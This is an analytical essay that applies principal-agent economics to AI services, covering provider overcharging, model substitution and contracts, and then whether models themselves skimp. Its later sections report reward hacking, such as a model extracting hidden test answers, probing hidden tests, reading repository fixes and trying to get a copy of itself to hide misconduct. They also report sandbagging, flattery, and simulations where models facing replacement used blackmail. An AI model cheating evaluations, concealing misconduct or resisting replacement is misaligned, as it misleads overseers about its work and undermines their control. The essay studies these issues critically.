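One defence is to make providers publish the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens at each step. Some false reports would then stand out, because the model could never have produced those tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest believable way to split a text into tokens is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a provider can profit without finding the longest split. In tests on 600 prompts with a small Llama model, a simple shortcut let a provider overcharge by up to 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how strictly the provider's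 settings excluded unlikely tokens. The tests used a high randomness setting, of the kind people choose for creative writing. They show that overcharging would be profitable, but not that any provider does it.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging per character instead. They prove that when the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, the provider has a reason to misreport unless that price depends only on the characters. A provider that switches can keep its average profit margin by setting the price per character to its old price per token times the average number of tokens per character.

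The provider's margin will still vary from text to text. Suppose a token costs the provider 4 to generate and the old price was 6 per token. If tokens average four characters, the new price is 1.5 per character. A text with five characters per token then brings in 7.5 per token, but one with 2.5 characters per token brings in only 3.75, less than its cost. Charging per character stops one kind of gaming, but it would also lead the provider to prefer customers whose languages the model breaks into longer tokens.

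Charging per character doesn't stop sellers from padding their answers either, since a longer answer still costs the buyer more. It also can't protect customers who pay for reasoning they never see.

Customers can also use audits. A follow-up paper, *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), describes a test in which a trusted third party queries a provider repeatedly. In theory, the test always catches misreporting eventually and is unlikely to flag an honest provider. But it checks whether the reported tokens match those the model generated, so a provider that makes the model write more would pass if it reported the extra tokens correctly.

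Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, studied that second kind of provider. They first padded the answers of four openly available models. The answers became more than ten times as long, but accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on average, so a customer would have little reason to complain about the content. To detect such padding, their audit sends each question twice, once unchanged and once in a form that encourages a longer answer. A normal model writes much more the second time, but a model that the provider has already pushed to write at length adds little.

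The audit raised an alarm in 85% of trials on average with 20 questions and 94% with 50, across providers that padded anything from none to all of their answers. False alarms averaged under 2%, although one model with a harmless instruction to be helpful triggered one 7% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then audited 15 commercial services that sold access to OpenAI models, and the audit flagged seven. They say this isn't conclusive evidence that any provider padded on purpose, because outsiders can't check what the services were running. All seven flagged services advertised newer models, while none of the four that sold the older GPT-4o mini were flagged. Chen and colleagues had set the audit's thresholds using other models, so it may have flagged some services only because their newer models respond less to encouragement. That can't be the whole explanation if the services ran the models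 they advertised, since three services offering the same newer models passed.

### Finding out which model ran

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that answers alone are often not enough to detect a substituted model. They trained text classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed version, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory and computing. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. But in an earlier study they cite, the same kind of classifier was right about 98% of the time for models from different families and about 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series.

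The hardest substitutions to detect may therefore be among the less harmful, since a compressed model keeps much of the original's ability. But Cai and colleagues warn that compression might affect a model's safety or introduce biases. Even when a provider has an innocent reason to switch models, the customer doesn't get what it paid for. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that sends requests to another model when the usual one is overloaded.

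Buyers learn little by asking a model what it is. In Cai and colleagues' tests, models could often name their family and developer, but gave reliable details of their size or compression less than 5% of the time. Buyers could check more reliably using the probabilities a model assigns to each token, but in March 2025 several major services didn't reveal them. Secure hardware that certifies which program it is running could give a firmer guarantee, if providers agreed to use it.

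The clearest signs of substitution come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that claim to give access to leading models without the official providers' regional restrictions, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. They tested three of the services in detail. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed a test that compares answers with a model's known "fingerprint", and three more deviated substantially. On medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

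A fingerprint test works with probabilities, so it can't prove which model ran, and technical faults could also lower a score. These figures cover three resellers chosen partly for their popularity, and can't be used to judge the official providers. A drop from 84% to 37% still matters to anyone who relies on the answers, whatever caused it.

A reseller can also send only some of its requests to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a way to estimate that share. In a test where every request went to a different model, the method raised an alarm 78% of the time but estimated the share at only 53%. A small change in the original model's randomness setting rarely triggered an alarm, but changing how hard the same model reasoned did so 61% of the time. That would be a false alarm about the model's identity, though a customer might well want to know about the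 change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a newer method that is meant to make such checks cheaper and covers 16 models from 10 families.

### Paying for a share of the result

Instead of trying to catch a provider using a cheaper model, the customer can make the better model more profitable. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a linear contract, under which the provider receives a fixed share α of the value of its results. The provider secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens to spend. In their model, accuracy rises with the number of tokens *x* but levels off:

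accuracy = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

Here *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and *k* is how quickly it gets there. The provider adds tokens until the last one earns only what it costs. If each token costs *c*, the provider spends

*x* = (1/*k*) × ln(α/τ), where τ = *c*/(*Mk*)

and spends nothing if its share is below τ. Many models also use some tokens before they produce any correct answers, which adds a fixed cost.

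Sreenivas and Larson estimated *M*, *k* and this initial expense by running openly available models on mathematics problems. The choices below follow from their estimates for Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, when the provider's share is about 37%. One unit of money is what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the customer.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
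|---|---|---|
| Highest possible accuracy | 50% | 82% |
| Tokens before any correct answers | 134 | 177 |
| Cost per token | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Tokens the provider would spend | about 695 | about 590 |
| Resulting accuracy | 47% | 70% |

At this share, the provider earns about the same from either model. Below it, the smaller model is more profitable, and above it, the larger one is. A tiny increase in the provider's share can raise accuracy by 23 percentage points, because the provider switches to the larger model as well as changing its effort.

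The customer has two sensible options. It can offer the provider about 14%, accept the smaller model and keep 37 units, or it can offer 37%, get the larger model and keep 45, so the second is better. If the customer could insist on the larger model, it would offer only 23% and keep 49. It therefore loses about 4 units because the provider's choice of model is hidden.

To test whether a provider would find the switching point in practice, Sreenivas and Larson trained a simple trial-and-error program for 2,000 rounds with varying shares. It learned to switch at 41%, compared with the predicted 37%. For two DeepSeek models, it switched at 82%, compared with a predicted 73%. In another pairing, the more capable model needed almost 1,000 tokens before it got anything right, and the program learned never to use it, as the theory predicted.

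These results show that the formulas describe the choice fairly well, but they don't show that real providers switch at such shares. Sreenivas and Larson picked the larger models' costs themselves, mostly so that a switching point would exist. They also assume the customer can check accuracy for free and knows the provider's costs.

That last assumption matters a lot. If the larger Llama model really costs 0.03 per token instead of 0.02, then by the same formulas the provider wouldn't switch to it until its share reached about 62%. A customer who offered 37% would get the smaller model and keep only 30 units, less than the 37 it would have kept by offering 14%. If the two costs are equally likely, the offers of 14% and 37% are about equally good. The customer faces much the same gamble as the householder who doesn't know the decorator's cost.

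Sreenivas and Larson cite a 2024 paper by Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Inbal Talgam-Cohen that designs payment schemes for AI-generated text that still work when the provider's costs are unknown. In the paper, the provider chooses from a list of models, and the customer pays according to measured quality.

### Checking only when it is worth it

Paying by results requires someone to judge the results, which can cost more than the work itself. In an extreme example from Saig and colleagues, a good model costs the provider 1 and produces work worth 2, while a bad model costs nothing and produces worthless work. Telling them apart requires an inspection that costs 1. That uses up the entire surplus the good model would create, so the customer gains nothing whichever model it pays for.

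The proposed remedy is an adaptive contract. The customer first makes a cheap check, such as measuring the length of an answer or running a few software tests, and then decides whether to pay for a thorough inspection. The contract sets out in advance which first results lead to an inspection and what the provider earns in each case.

Saig and colleagues calculated the best such contract for three older OpenAI models, using their answers to 805 prompts. The cheap check tested whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the costly one compared it with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the customer runs the comparison only on short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. It pays $0.03 for each long answer. Under these terms, the provider does best by using GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. The customer gains an average of $1.00 per answer, 14%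 more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt.

The dollar figures depend on the assumptions that each winning answer is worth $2 to the customer and that the provider can change the length of its answers only by changing the model. Length helps indicate which model was used because the cheaper GPT-4o mini tended to write more than GPT-4o. A provider that knew the payment rule could tell the cheaper model to be brief, and the customer would then have to recalculate the payments.

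Software tests are harder to influence in this way. In a second application, Saig and colleagues used the success rates of six OpenAI models on 500 programming problems. The customer ran two tests first and could then run eight more. The customer did best to continue after two passes when testing was cheap, and after two failures when it cost more. When testing was expensive enough, the customer did best to stop after two tests whatever the result. When the number of tests could vary, the best combination was 3 tests at first and 17 more if needed.

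Such contracts are easy to compute when there are only a few models, or when the two checks are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model. In the second case, the best contract needs to pay for only one combination of results. In general, however, even finding a contract within a fixed factor of the best is NP-hard.

In theory, a customer could save money by inspecting answers at random. Instead of inspecting every answer and paying 10 for a good one, the customer could inspect one in ten and pay 100 for a good one found that way. The provider's average pay would stay the same, while the cost of inspection would fall by nine tenths. Inspecting one in a thousand and paying 10,000 would be cheaper still, and because the customer could always inspect less and pay more, no contract is the cheapest. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical, because few customers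 could afford the payments and even a slightly risk-averse provider would refuse. They show that a best contract does exist if inspection can only reduce the payment, or if the customer can't commit to how often it will inspect.

### Markets where nobody knows how good an agent is

The work on token reporting, padding, substitution, linear contracts and adaptive contracts is about hidden action. In its models, the provider's costs are either known or left out, except in the 2024 paper by Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, which allows for unknown costs.

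*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) models a labour market in which AI agents choose their own jobs. An agent has a hidden type θ, which covers its abilities, and takes a hidden action *a*, such as the amount of computation it uses on a job. The job produces a value *Z*(θ, *a*), which also depends on chance, and costs the agent *c*(θ, *a*). The client sees only *Z*, so the payment *p* can depend only on *Z*. The agent earns *p*(*Z*) − *c*(θ, *a*), and the client keeps *Z* − *p*(*Z*). Either can refuse the deal and receive nothing.

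Because the cost depends on the agent's type, an agent in this model could accept only the jobs that cost it little. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar use the model to argue that agents will need to judge their own abilities and anticipate their competitors. They don't work out the best contract or test the model in an experiment. Their agent doesn't fully know its own type and has to pay for trials to learn more, so an AI agent might misjudge which tasks are low-cost for it.

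An agent's reputation is what clients believe about its type after seeing its past results, reviews and test scores. A good reputation lets the agent charge more, which gives it a reason to do good work now even if its current pay is fixed.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a market in which language models choose each round between bidding for jobs and training to improve a skill. An agent's skill is hidden, but everyone can see its reputation for each type of task. The market gives jobs to agents with good reputations and low bids, with some randomness. In the standard version, reputation has a weight of 0.6 and price a weight of 0.4, so an agent with a reputation of 0.5 out of 1 must bid about half as much as one with a reputation of 0.8 to be equally attractive.

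Recent jobs count most towards reputation. Under one of the simulation settings, an agent with a long perfect record has a reputation of about 0.93 if newcomers start at 0.5. One complete failure cuts it to about 0.80, and a perfect job after that raises it only to 0.82. An agent that does poor work therefore loses future jobs, even when the client has already paid in full.

Reputation alone was a weak incentive compared with pay. When Chiu and colleagues switched from fixed payments to payments based on the quality of the work, clients' average benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. Agents also trained more on average, but this effect was less consistent. Publishing the winning prices made agents undercut each other, and winning bids late in the simulation fell from 71% to 61% of the client's budget.

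Reputation also concentrated the work among a few agents, because a software agent can take on many jobs at once. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every agent gets the same amount and close to 1 when one agent gets everything. In a version where 100 agents acted at random, it was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 when agents had a separate reputation for each of 64 types.

The simulation leaves out the cost of computing. Skill affects how well an agent does a job but not what the job costs, so no agent has a reason to turn down a job because of its cost. The simulation also treats jobs of the same type as equally hard. If some were harder, a reputation based only on results would penalise the agents that took them, much as the published death rates made surgeons wary of the sickest patients.

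Reputation also works only if it stays attached to whoever does the work. A provider can build a good reputation with one model and then switch to another without telling buyers. A seller who can close and reopen under a new name also has little to lose from a bad reputation. Of the 17 resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*, 15 belonged to individuals whose identity customers couldn't verify, and four had shut down by the time the paper appeared.

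Chiu and colleagues suggest that perfect, free checks on quality would make reputation unnecessary and leave agents to compete on price alone. With such checks, the retailer would know whether the provider had resolved an enquiry, but not what it would have cost the provider to resolve the enquiries it passed on.

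## Do AI models themselves take the cheap route?

A provider saves on computing because it pays the bill, but the model that does the work pays nothing, earns no wage and has no known equivalent of fatigue. If a model still favours some tasks over others, or finishes a job without doing it properly, something else must be acting as a cost.

Human effort is a poor guide to what might count as effort for an AI model. Economists use standard laboratory chores to measure how hard people are willing to work. *Artificial Effort*, a 2026 paper, tests GPT, Gemini and Claude models on these chores and finds that accuracy depends mainly on how powerful the model is. It warns that a chore may no longer measure anyone's effort if models can do it accurately and cheaply.

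### What could play the part of cost

A length penalty in training is one possible reason for a model to take shortcuts. Suppose training gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and deducts 0.02 for every 1,000 tokens. Working a problem through takes 20,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, for an average reward of 0.5. A quick estimate takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, for an average of 0.58. Training then rewards the estimate more, even if users would rather have the worked solution.

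Limits on time and context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent may take 100 steps and has ten files to repair. Nine need 10 steps each and one needs 60. If the agent repairs the hard file, it has steps left for only four others. If its score is the number of files repaired, it does better to skip the hard one and repair the other nine.

An honest attempt at a hard task may also be less likely to earn a reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a program passes the tests one time in ten, while code written only to satisfy the tests passes six times in ten. If training rewards every pass, it will strengthen the second approach more often, even when both use the same number of tokens.

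Finally, training may leave a model with unintended preferences between tasks. These can act like a cost because they lead the model to pick one task over another when it has the choice.

| What plays the part of cost | What the developer can measure | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty in training | The penalty, which the developer sets | How far it affects work unlike the training tasks |
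| Limits on context and time | The limits and the tokens used | How much a new task will need |
| Lower chance of reward | Success rates over repeated runs | The chance of success on one new task |
| Learned preferences | Choices between tasks, and some internal activity | Preferences in situations nobody has tested |

Much of this is less private than a human worker's cost. A developer can run the same task a hundred times from the same starting point, which no employer can do with a person, and can also examine the model's internal activity. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that uses the internal activity of two openly available models to predict which of two tasks they will choose. Changing that activity in one of them, Gemma-3-27B, strongly affected which task the model completed. But the preferences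 depended on the character the model was playing, so a measurement in one role may not hold in another.

Customers can do less of this, especially when the provider hides the reasoning. The model may not know its costs either. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that models couldn't reliably choose the right effort level for a task from its description alone. An agent that can't tell in advance which tasks need little effort can't select them for that reason, though it may discover partway through that a task is hard and cut the work short.

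### Effort on easy and hard tasks

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several settings on mathematics, science questions and two kinds of computer work. They then compared costs on the tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort did not affect success.

The models did not economise on these software tasks. The average cost per task for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at higher effort, and the number of calls to the model roughly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4. In the most extreme case, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest. Raising the effort setting tended to multiply the cost of all tasks by a similar factor, rather than adding cost mainly on hard ones.

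Switching reasoning off didn't always save money either. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling model, cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as it did at low effort, and averaged 21.5 calls per task rather than 5.4. A worker who bore the cost of each step would have a reason to stop sooner, so these results don't look like an agent saving tokens for its own benefit.

Results from one set of computer tasks weakly suggest that hard tasks get less of the extra care. Between the lowest and highest settings compared, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both settings, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. The model may have given up too easily, or it may never have got far enough to have anything to check.

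### Which tasks models choose

The most direct evidence on task choice comes from Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They offered 20 models from ten providers two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other, and made the models do the version they picked. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model faced 900 choices.

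At the same output length, the models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This gap tended to be wider for more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of ability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among nine that did not reason, though the 0.58 could be due to chance.

Saving tokens can't fully explain this, because the models avoid creative tasks of the same length less. More capable models also used their tools more when Wang and colleagues gave them free time. A model trained to give correct answers might choose the shorter list of temperature conversions to avoid errors, since each conversion, unlike a metaphor, has a single correct answer. If a model gets each conversion right 99.5% of the time, it will complete a list of 80 without a mistake 67% of the time, but a list of 160 only 45% of the time.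 Marking each item separately, or giving the model a conversion tool, would help to test this explanation.

The experiment also let the models choose. Nobody needed the longer list, so picking the shorter one harmed no one. This differs from cutting short a job that a user has assigned.

In a second experiment, the models chose which questions to answer and tended to avoid those whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. Based on the fitted scores, they picked such a question about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one. In a third, they preferred professional, scientific and technical work to real estate work. Neither pattern looks like a simple preference for easy work. Wang and colleagues had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't trace where the preferences came from.

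Developers publish some tests of this kind. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards, the documents it releases with its Claude models, cover preferences along five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Of these, difficulty is the closest to a private cost. These tests cover only Anthropic's models.

Most such tests force a choice between two tasks, so they can't show whether the model would rather do neither. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a test with an option to decline, which corresponds to refusal in a participation constraint. Its 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks come in versions that differ only in who benefits, such as a user, a third party or nobody. A model that declined tedious work only when nobody would read it would cause little trouble for a principal.

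### Do preferences and promised rewards change the work?

A model's preferences matter more if they affect how well it does its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models would write better for causes they favoured. They had each model rank outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or enacting different policies. They then asked for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition.

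Other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome had been offered. They preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no different from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. But when Zhou and Ackerman simply stressed that doing well was important, the judges preferred the resulting texts 76.8% of the time, and 25 of the 28 combinations clearly improved.

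The models were therefore not already producing their best work. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because the plea for effort also led to longer texts in three of the four tasks, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. Still, the result is consistent with skimping, even though the promised rewards didn't reduce it.

The outcome did matter when it was harmful. After removing refusals, Zhou and Ackerman found that texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. They say this looks like sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The term also covers models that deliberately score low on ability tests, much as a low-cost agent poses as a high-cost one. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to oppose, so their result doesn't show that models underperform to avoid work.

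Their experiment also concerned preferences about the world and didn't test whether models do tedious tasks worse than creative ones. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models choose between 1,500 pairs of tasks, and in separate runs a judge rates the effort and quality of their answers. Comparing the choices with the ratings would show whether models also do worse work on the tasks they avoid.

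Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes that personal AI assistants should earn computing time, permissions and continued service through verified results. Most of the evidence comes from a simulation, where the agent responds to incentives because Su programmed it to choose the effort that maximises a payoff. Su also tested two real models on 60 tasks, each under four conditions. In two of these conditions, Su told the models in the prompt that a bonus and "continued employment" depended on success.

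With the usual model and computing budget, the models completed 54 tasks without this message and 52 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Under a more generous setup, they completed all 60 tasks either way. Only the 15 scheduling tasks were hard enough to leave room for improvement, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The models falsely claimed success on at most one task in 60.

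The generous arrangement raised success on the scheduling tasks from 60% to 100% without the bonus message. But it sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, allowed that model more reasoning and gave it a second attempt after a failure. The improvement therefore shows the value of more computing and another try, not that a model works harder for a reward. Su's abstract gives a *p*-value of 0.008 for the rise from 60% to 100%, but the detailed results give that value for overall success with the bonus message and 0.032 for overall success without it. Su tested one kind of promise and found no response to it, and the rest of the incentive scheme remains a proposal.

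### Earning the score without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. It can be the easiest way to complete a task, since the model gets the reward without doing the hard part.

In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods instead of solving some tasks as intended. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests.

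| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The last figure is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several long tasks. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. METR found that this model cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

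A principal who saw only the scores would therefore get a very different impression from one who inspected the work. METR also reports incidents that OpenAI shared with it, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. OpenAI had the right to review the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Experiments by Sun and colleagues show that hacking does not necessarily save effort. Some of their software tasks came with the project's full history, which could include the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at a much higher setting. It seems to have used some of its extra effort to look for the answer, whereas a model that took shortcuts to avoid work should have read the fix more often at low effort.

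Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. At the higher setting, the model still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks, but the restrictions blocked every attempt. Its success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Since the tasks were the same, these percentages must overlap, so on at least a third of the tasks the model read the fix when it was available and solved the task when it wasn't. The model ran each task only once and may have read some fixes only to check its own work, but those cases are hard to explain by a lack of ability.

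### Reward hacking as shifted effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of effort to AI models. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, but the evaluation covers only some of them. It acts as if each quality had this weight:

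Measured quality: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*

Unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)*w*

Here *w* is the quality's true value to the principal and *r* is the reward the evaluation gives for it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent instead of the principal's own aims. (It has nothing to do with the λ in the example of the analyst and the writer.)

Suppose there are two qualities, each worth 1 to the principal, and the quality achieved is the square root of the effort spent. The evaluation measures only one of them and rewards it at 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent gives a weight of 1 to the measured quality and 0.5 to the other, so it spends 80% of its effort on the measured one. An even split would be best for the principal, who loses about 5% of the possible value. If λ is 0.8, the agent spends 96% of its effort on the measured quality, and the loss rises to about 17%.

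Wang and Huang prove that an agent of this kind always puts too little effort into unmeasured qualities. They also show how a developer could use the weights to predict what a model will overdo. For example, if human raters can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward for pleasing people may exceed the true value of pleasing them, and the model will flatter them.

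The proof depends on the assumed weights. Wang and Huang say that reward hacking is unavoidable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work, but their formula covers only evaluations that ignore some qualities completely. A grade that summed the two qualities would have only one dimension, yet an agent that maximised it would still split its effort evenly. In practice, graders can rarely judge every quality so accurately, which makes the result plausible but not inevitable. The agent in the model also always uses its whole effort budget, so the model doesn't cover agents that reduce their total effort.

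Wang and Huang next prove that, when tools can interact in pairs, the share of qualities an evaluator can check falls towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. With one quality per tool and one per pair, four tools create 10 qualities to check, 20 tools create 210, and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator that can check two qualities per tool covers 80% of them with four tools, 19% with 20, and 4% with 100.

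Their further claim that reward hacking gets worse without limit doesn't follow from the model. With the same square-root rule, equal values and λ = 0.5, the principal loses 2.4% of the possible value with four tools, 5.0% with 20 and only 1.7% with 100. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, it gives the agent little reason to depart from the principal's aims. A wider range of tools may still create more opportunities to cheat, but this model doesn't prove that it does.

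Other claims have less support. Wang and Huang offer only an intuition for the idea that better evaluation and better-internalised aims reinforce each other. They also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that greater capability could then leave the principal worse off. They give only a partial argument for these conjectures, and they test none of their claims on a real model.

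### Systems of AI agents as principals and agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to systems in which a supervising model divides a job among other models. Its first premise is that each of these agents has information that doesn't automatically reach the supervisor, such as its own instructions, tool results and reasoning.

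The second premise is that full observation would be difficult. A human supervisor might need longer to check every step than to do the task, and a model's written reasoning may not be what led to its decision. A supervising model works faster but can process only a limited amount of text at once, and tends to lose information in long texts. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the supervisor will lack some relevant information when it has to act.

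This is convincing, but a principal-agent problem also needs conflicting goals. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models facing replacement used blackmail or leaked secrets. They argue that scheming is rational for an agent that has its own goals, has private information and knows it is being overseen. Hiding its present actions is moral hazard, while pretending to share the principal's goals in order to gain trust and exploit it later is adverse selection.

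The cited experiments show that models can act against their principals in staged conflicts, but not that a model checking invoices in an ordinary system has goals of its own. A more mundane conflict would be enough to cause the problem of cheap tasks, such as a habit of choosing whatever is most likely to pass a check. Rauba and colleagues don't test for this kind of conflict.

The first of three objections they answer is that even people don't behave like the rational agents of economics, so models may not either. They reply that rationality is a useful simplification, and that it may suit models better than people because developers train models to maximise an objective. But a model trained this way may repeat what used to earn reward, even where it no longer does.

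Another objection is that better technology could let supervisors see everything. Rauba and colleagues reply that a model's internal calculations may remain unreadable, and that if monitoring cost nothing there would be little reason to delegate. The second point is too strong, since a supervisor might still delegate to get ten tasks done at once.

The remaining objection is that incentives designed for people may not work on AI systems. Rauba and colleagues reply that a designer can restrict what agents can do or reward them for costly work. Rewards, unlike restrictions, depend on what motivates a model, and neither Zhou and Ackerman nor Su found that models responded to the rewards promised in their experiments.

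Rauba and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what a contract with a model would be. They suggest treating the model's public release as the moment the contract is made. Even then, an agent inside such a system usually can't negotiate its terms or leave for a better offer, so the participation constraint has no obvious counterpart.

### A choice, a habit or a lack of ability

A model that leaves out the hard part of a job may be weighing the effort required, repeating behavior that training rewarded, or unable to do better. These explanations predict different behavior when conditions change.

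| Change in conditions | Choice by cost | Habit from training | Lack of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the model's best work | Little change unless the request alters costs or rewards | May improve if training taught it to respond | Little improvement |
| Block the shortcut | Does the task properly if that is worth the cost | Keeps trying the shortcut at first | Fails the task |
| Make the shortcut unprofitable | Stops using it at once, even on unfamiliar tasks | Keeps using it in familiar settings | May stop, but still can't do the task |

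Lack of ability is the easiest explanation to rule out in particular cases. Where texts improved after the models were urged to try harder, the original versions could not have been their best work, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved many software tasks without the fixes it had read elsewhere. But its success rate fell by 18 percentage points without access to those fixes, so it may have needed them on other tasks.

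The evidence fits habit better than a calculation of effort. GPT-5.6 Sol kept trying to look up answers when this couldn't work, and used shortcuts more when it had more effort to spend. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when five models chose their own goals. People explored gradually, while most of the models either kept using a single solution they had found or performed surprisingly badly. The concealment attempts METR reports are harder to explain as habit. They suggest that a model can take oversight into account, but not that it was trying to avoid effort.

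A better test would change how many tokens a task takes without changing the task. A developer could give a model a list of sorting and metaphor tasks that it can do reliably, set a fixed number of tokens for the whole list, and let it choose which tasks to do. In some runs, the model would also have a tool that sorts words in one step. If the model chose tasks to save tokens, it should take on more sorting in those runs. If it still avoided sorting, a learned dislike would be the better explanation. If it took on the sorting but got it wrong, the problem would be ability.

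The same test could show whether the cost is private. Before each run, the model and the developer would both predict how many tokens each task will take, with the developer using records of earlier runs. The model would have the kind of hidden knowledge that gives a human worker an information rent only if its predictions were better than the developer's.

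## Which remedies carry over from human workers to AI systems?

Economists developed most of their remedies for agents who want money, can turn work down and have something to lose. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that the traditional ways of controlling an agent, which he groups into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may all fail on AI systems. His argument concerns the model that does the work. But the provider that sells the work is a company, so remedies designed for companies apply to it almost unchanged.

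| Assumption behind the remedies | Person | Provider | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cares about payment | Yes, along with norms and reputation | Yes | Training rewards shape it, but rewards promised in a prompt have had no clear effect |
| The agent can refuse | Usually | Yes, unless its contract forbids it | It can decline some tasks but has no better offer to take |
| The agent dislikes risk | Usually | Less so if it has many contracts | Not if training maximises average reward |
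| The principal can't see the cost | Usually true | True for customers | Partly true, since the developer can measure a lot |
| Courts can enforce the contract | Yes | Yes | Not against the model itself |
| The principal understands the agent's options | Often | Less often | Least often |

### Paying, refusing and enforcing

A bonus works on a person who wants the money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey as saying that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and maximise whatever people program them to maximise. A developer could build a model that valued its own wealth, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the same conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Similarly, a model that valued its own freedom might respond to the threat of punishment, but it would also have a reason to resist being shut down.

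The closest thing to pay is the reward in training, which determines what behavior the model learns to repeat. Training a model to choose from a menu of contracts is possible in principle but would have little point, because the developer sets the reward and can measure most of the cost directly.

Kolt also argues that incentives often target the wrong problem, because an AI agent that fails may be incapable rather than unwilling. His example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies in an unfamiliar situation. The retailer's small model resolves one hard enquiry in ten, and promising it a bonus wouldn't make it more capable. Paying the provider more could help, because the provider can switch to the large model. But incapacity doesn't explain every failure, since GPT-5.6 Sol looked up fixes for some software problems that it could solve without them.

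A model is usually assigned its tasks. If it can't refuse them, the principal has no participation constraint to satisfy and doesn't have to leave it an information rent. Taking away the right to refuse prevents the agent from turning down costly tasks, which Ellis calls dumping, but the agent can still do them badly, which Ellis calls skimping.

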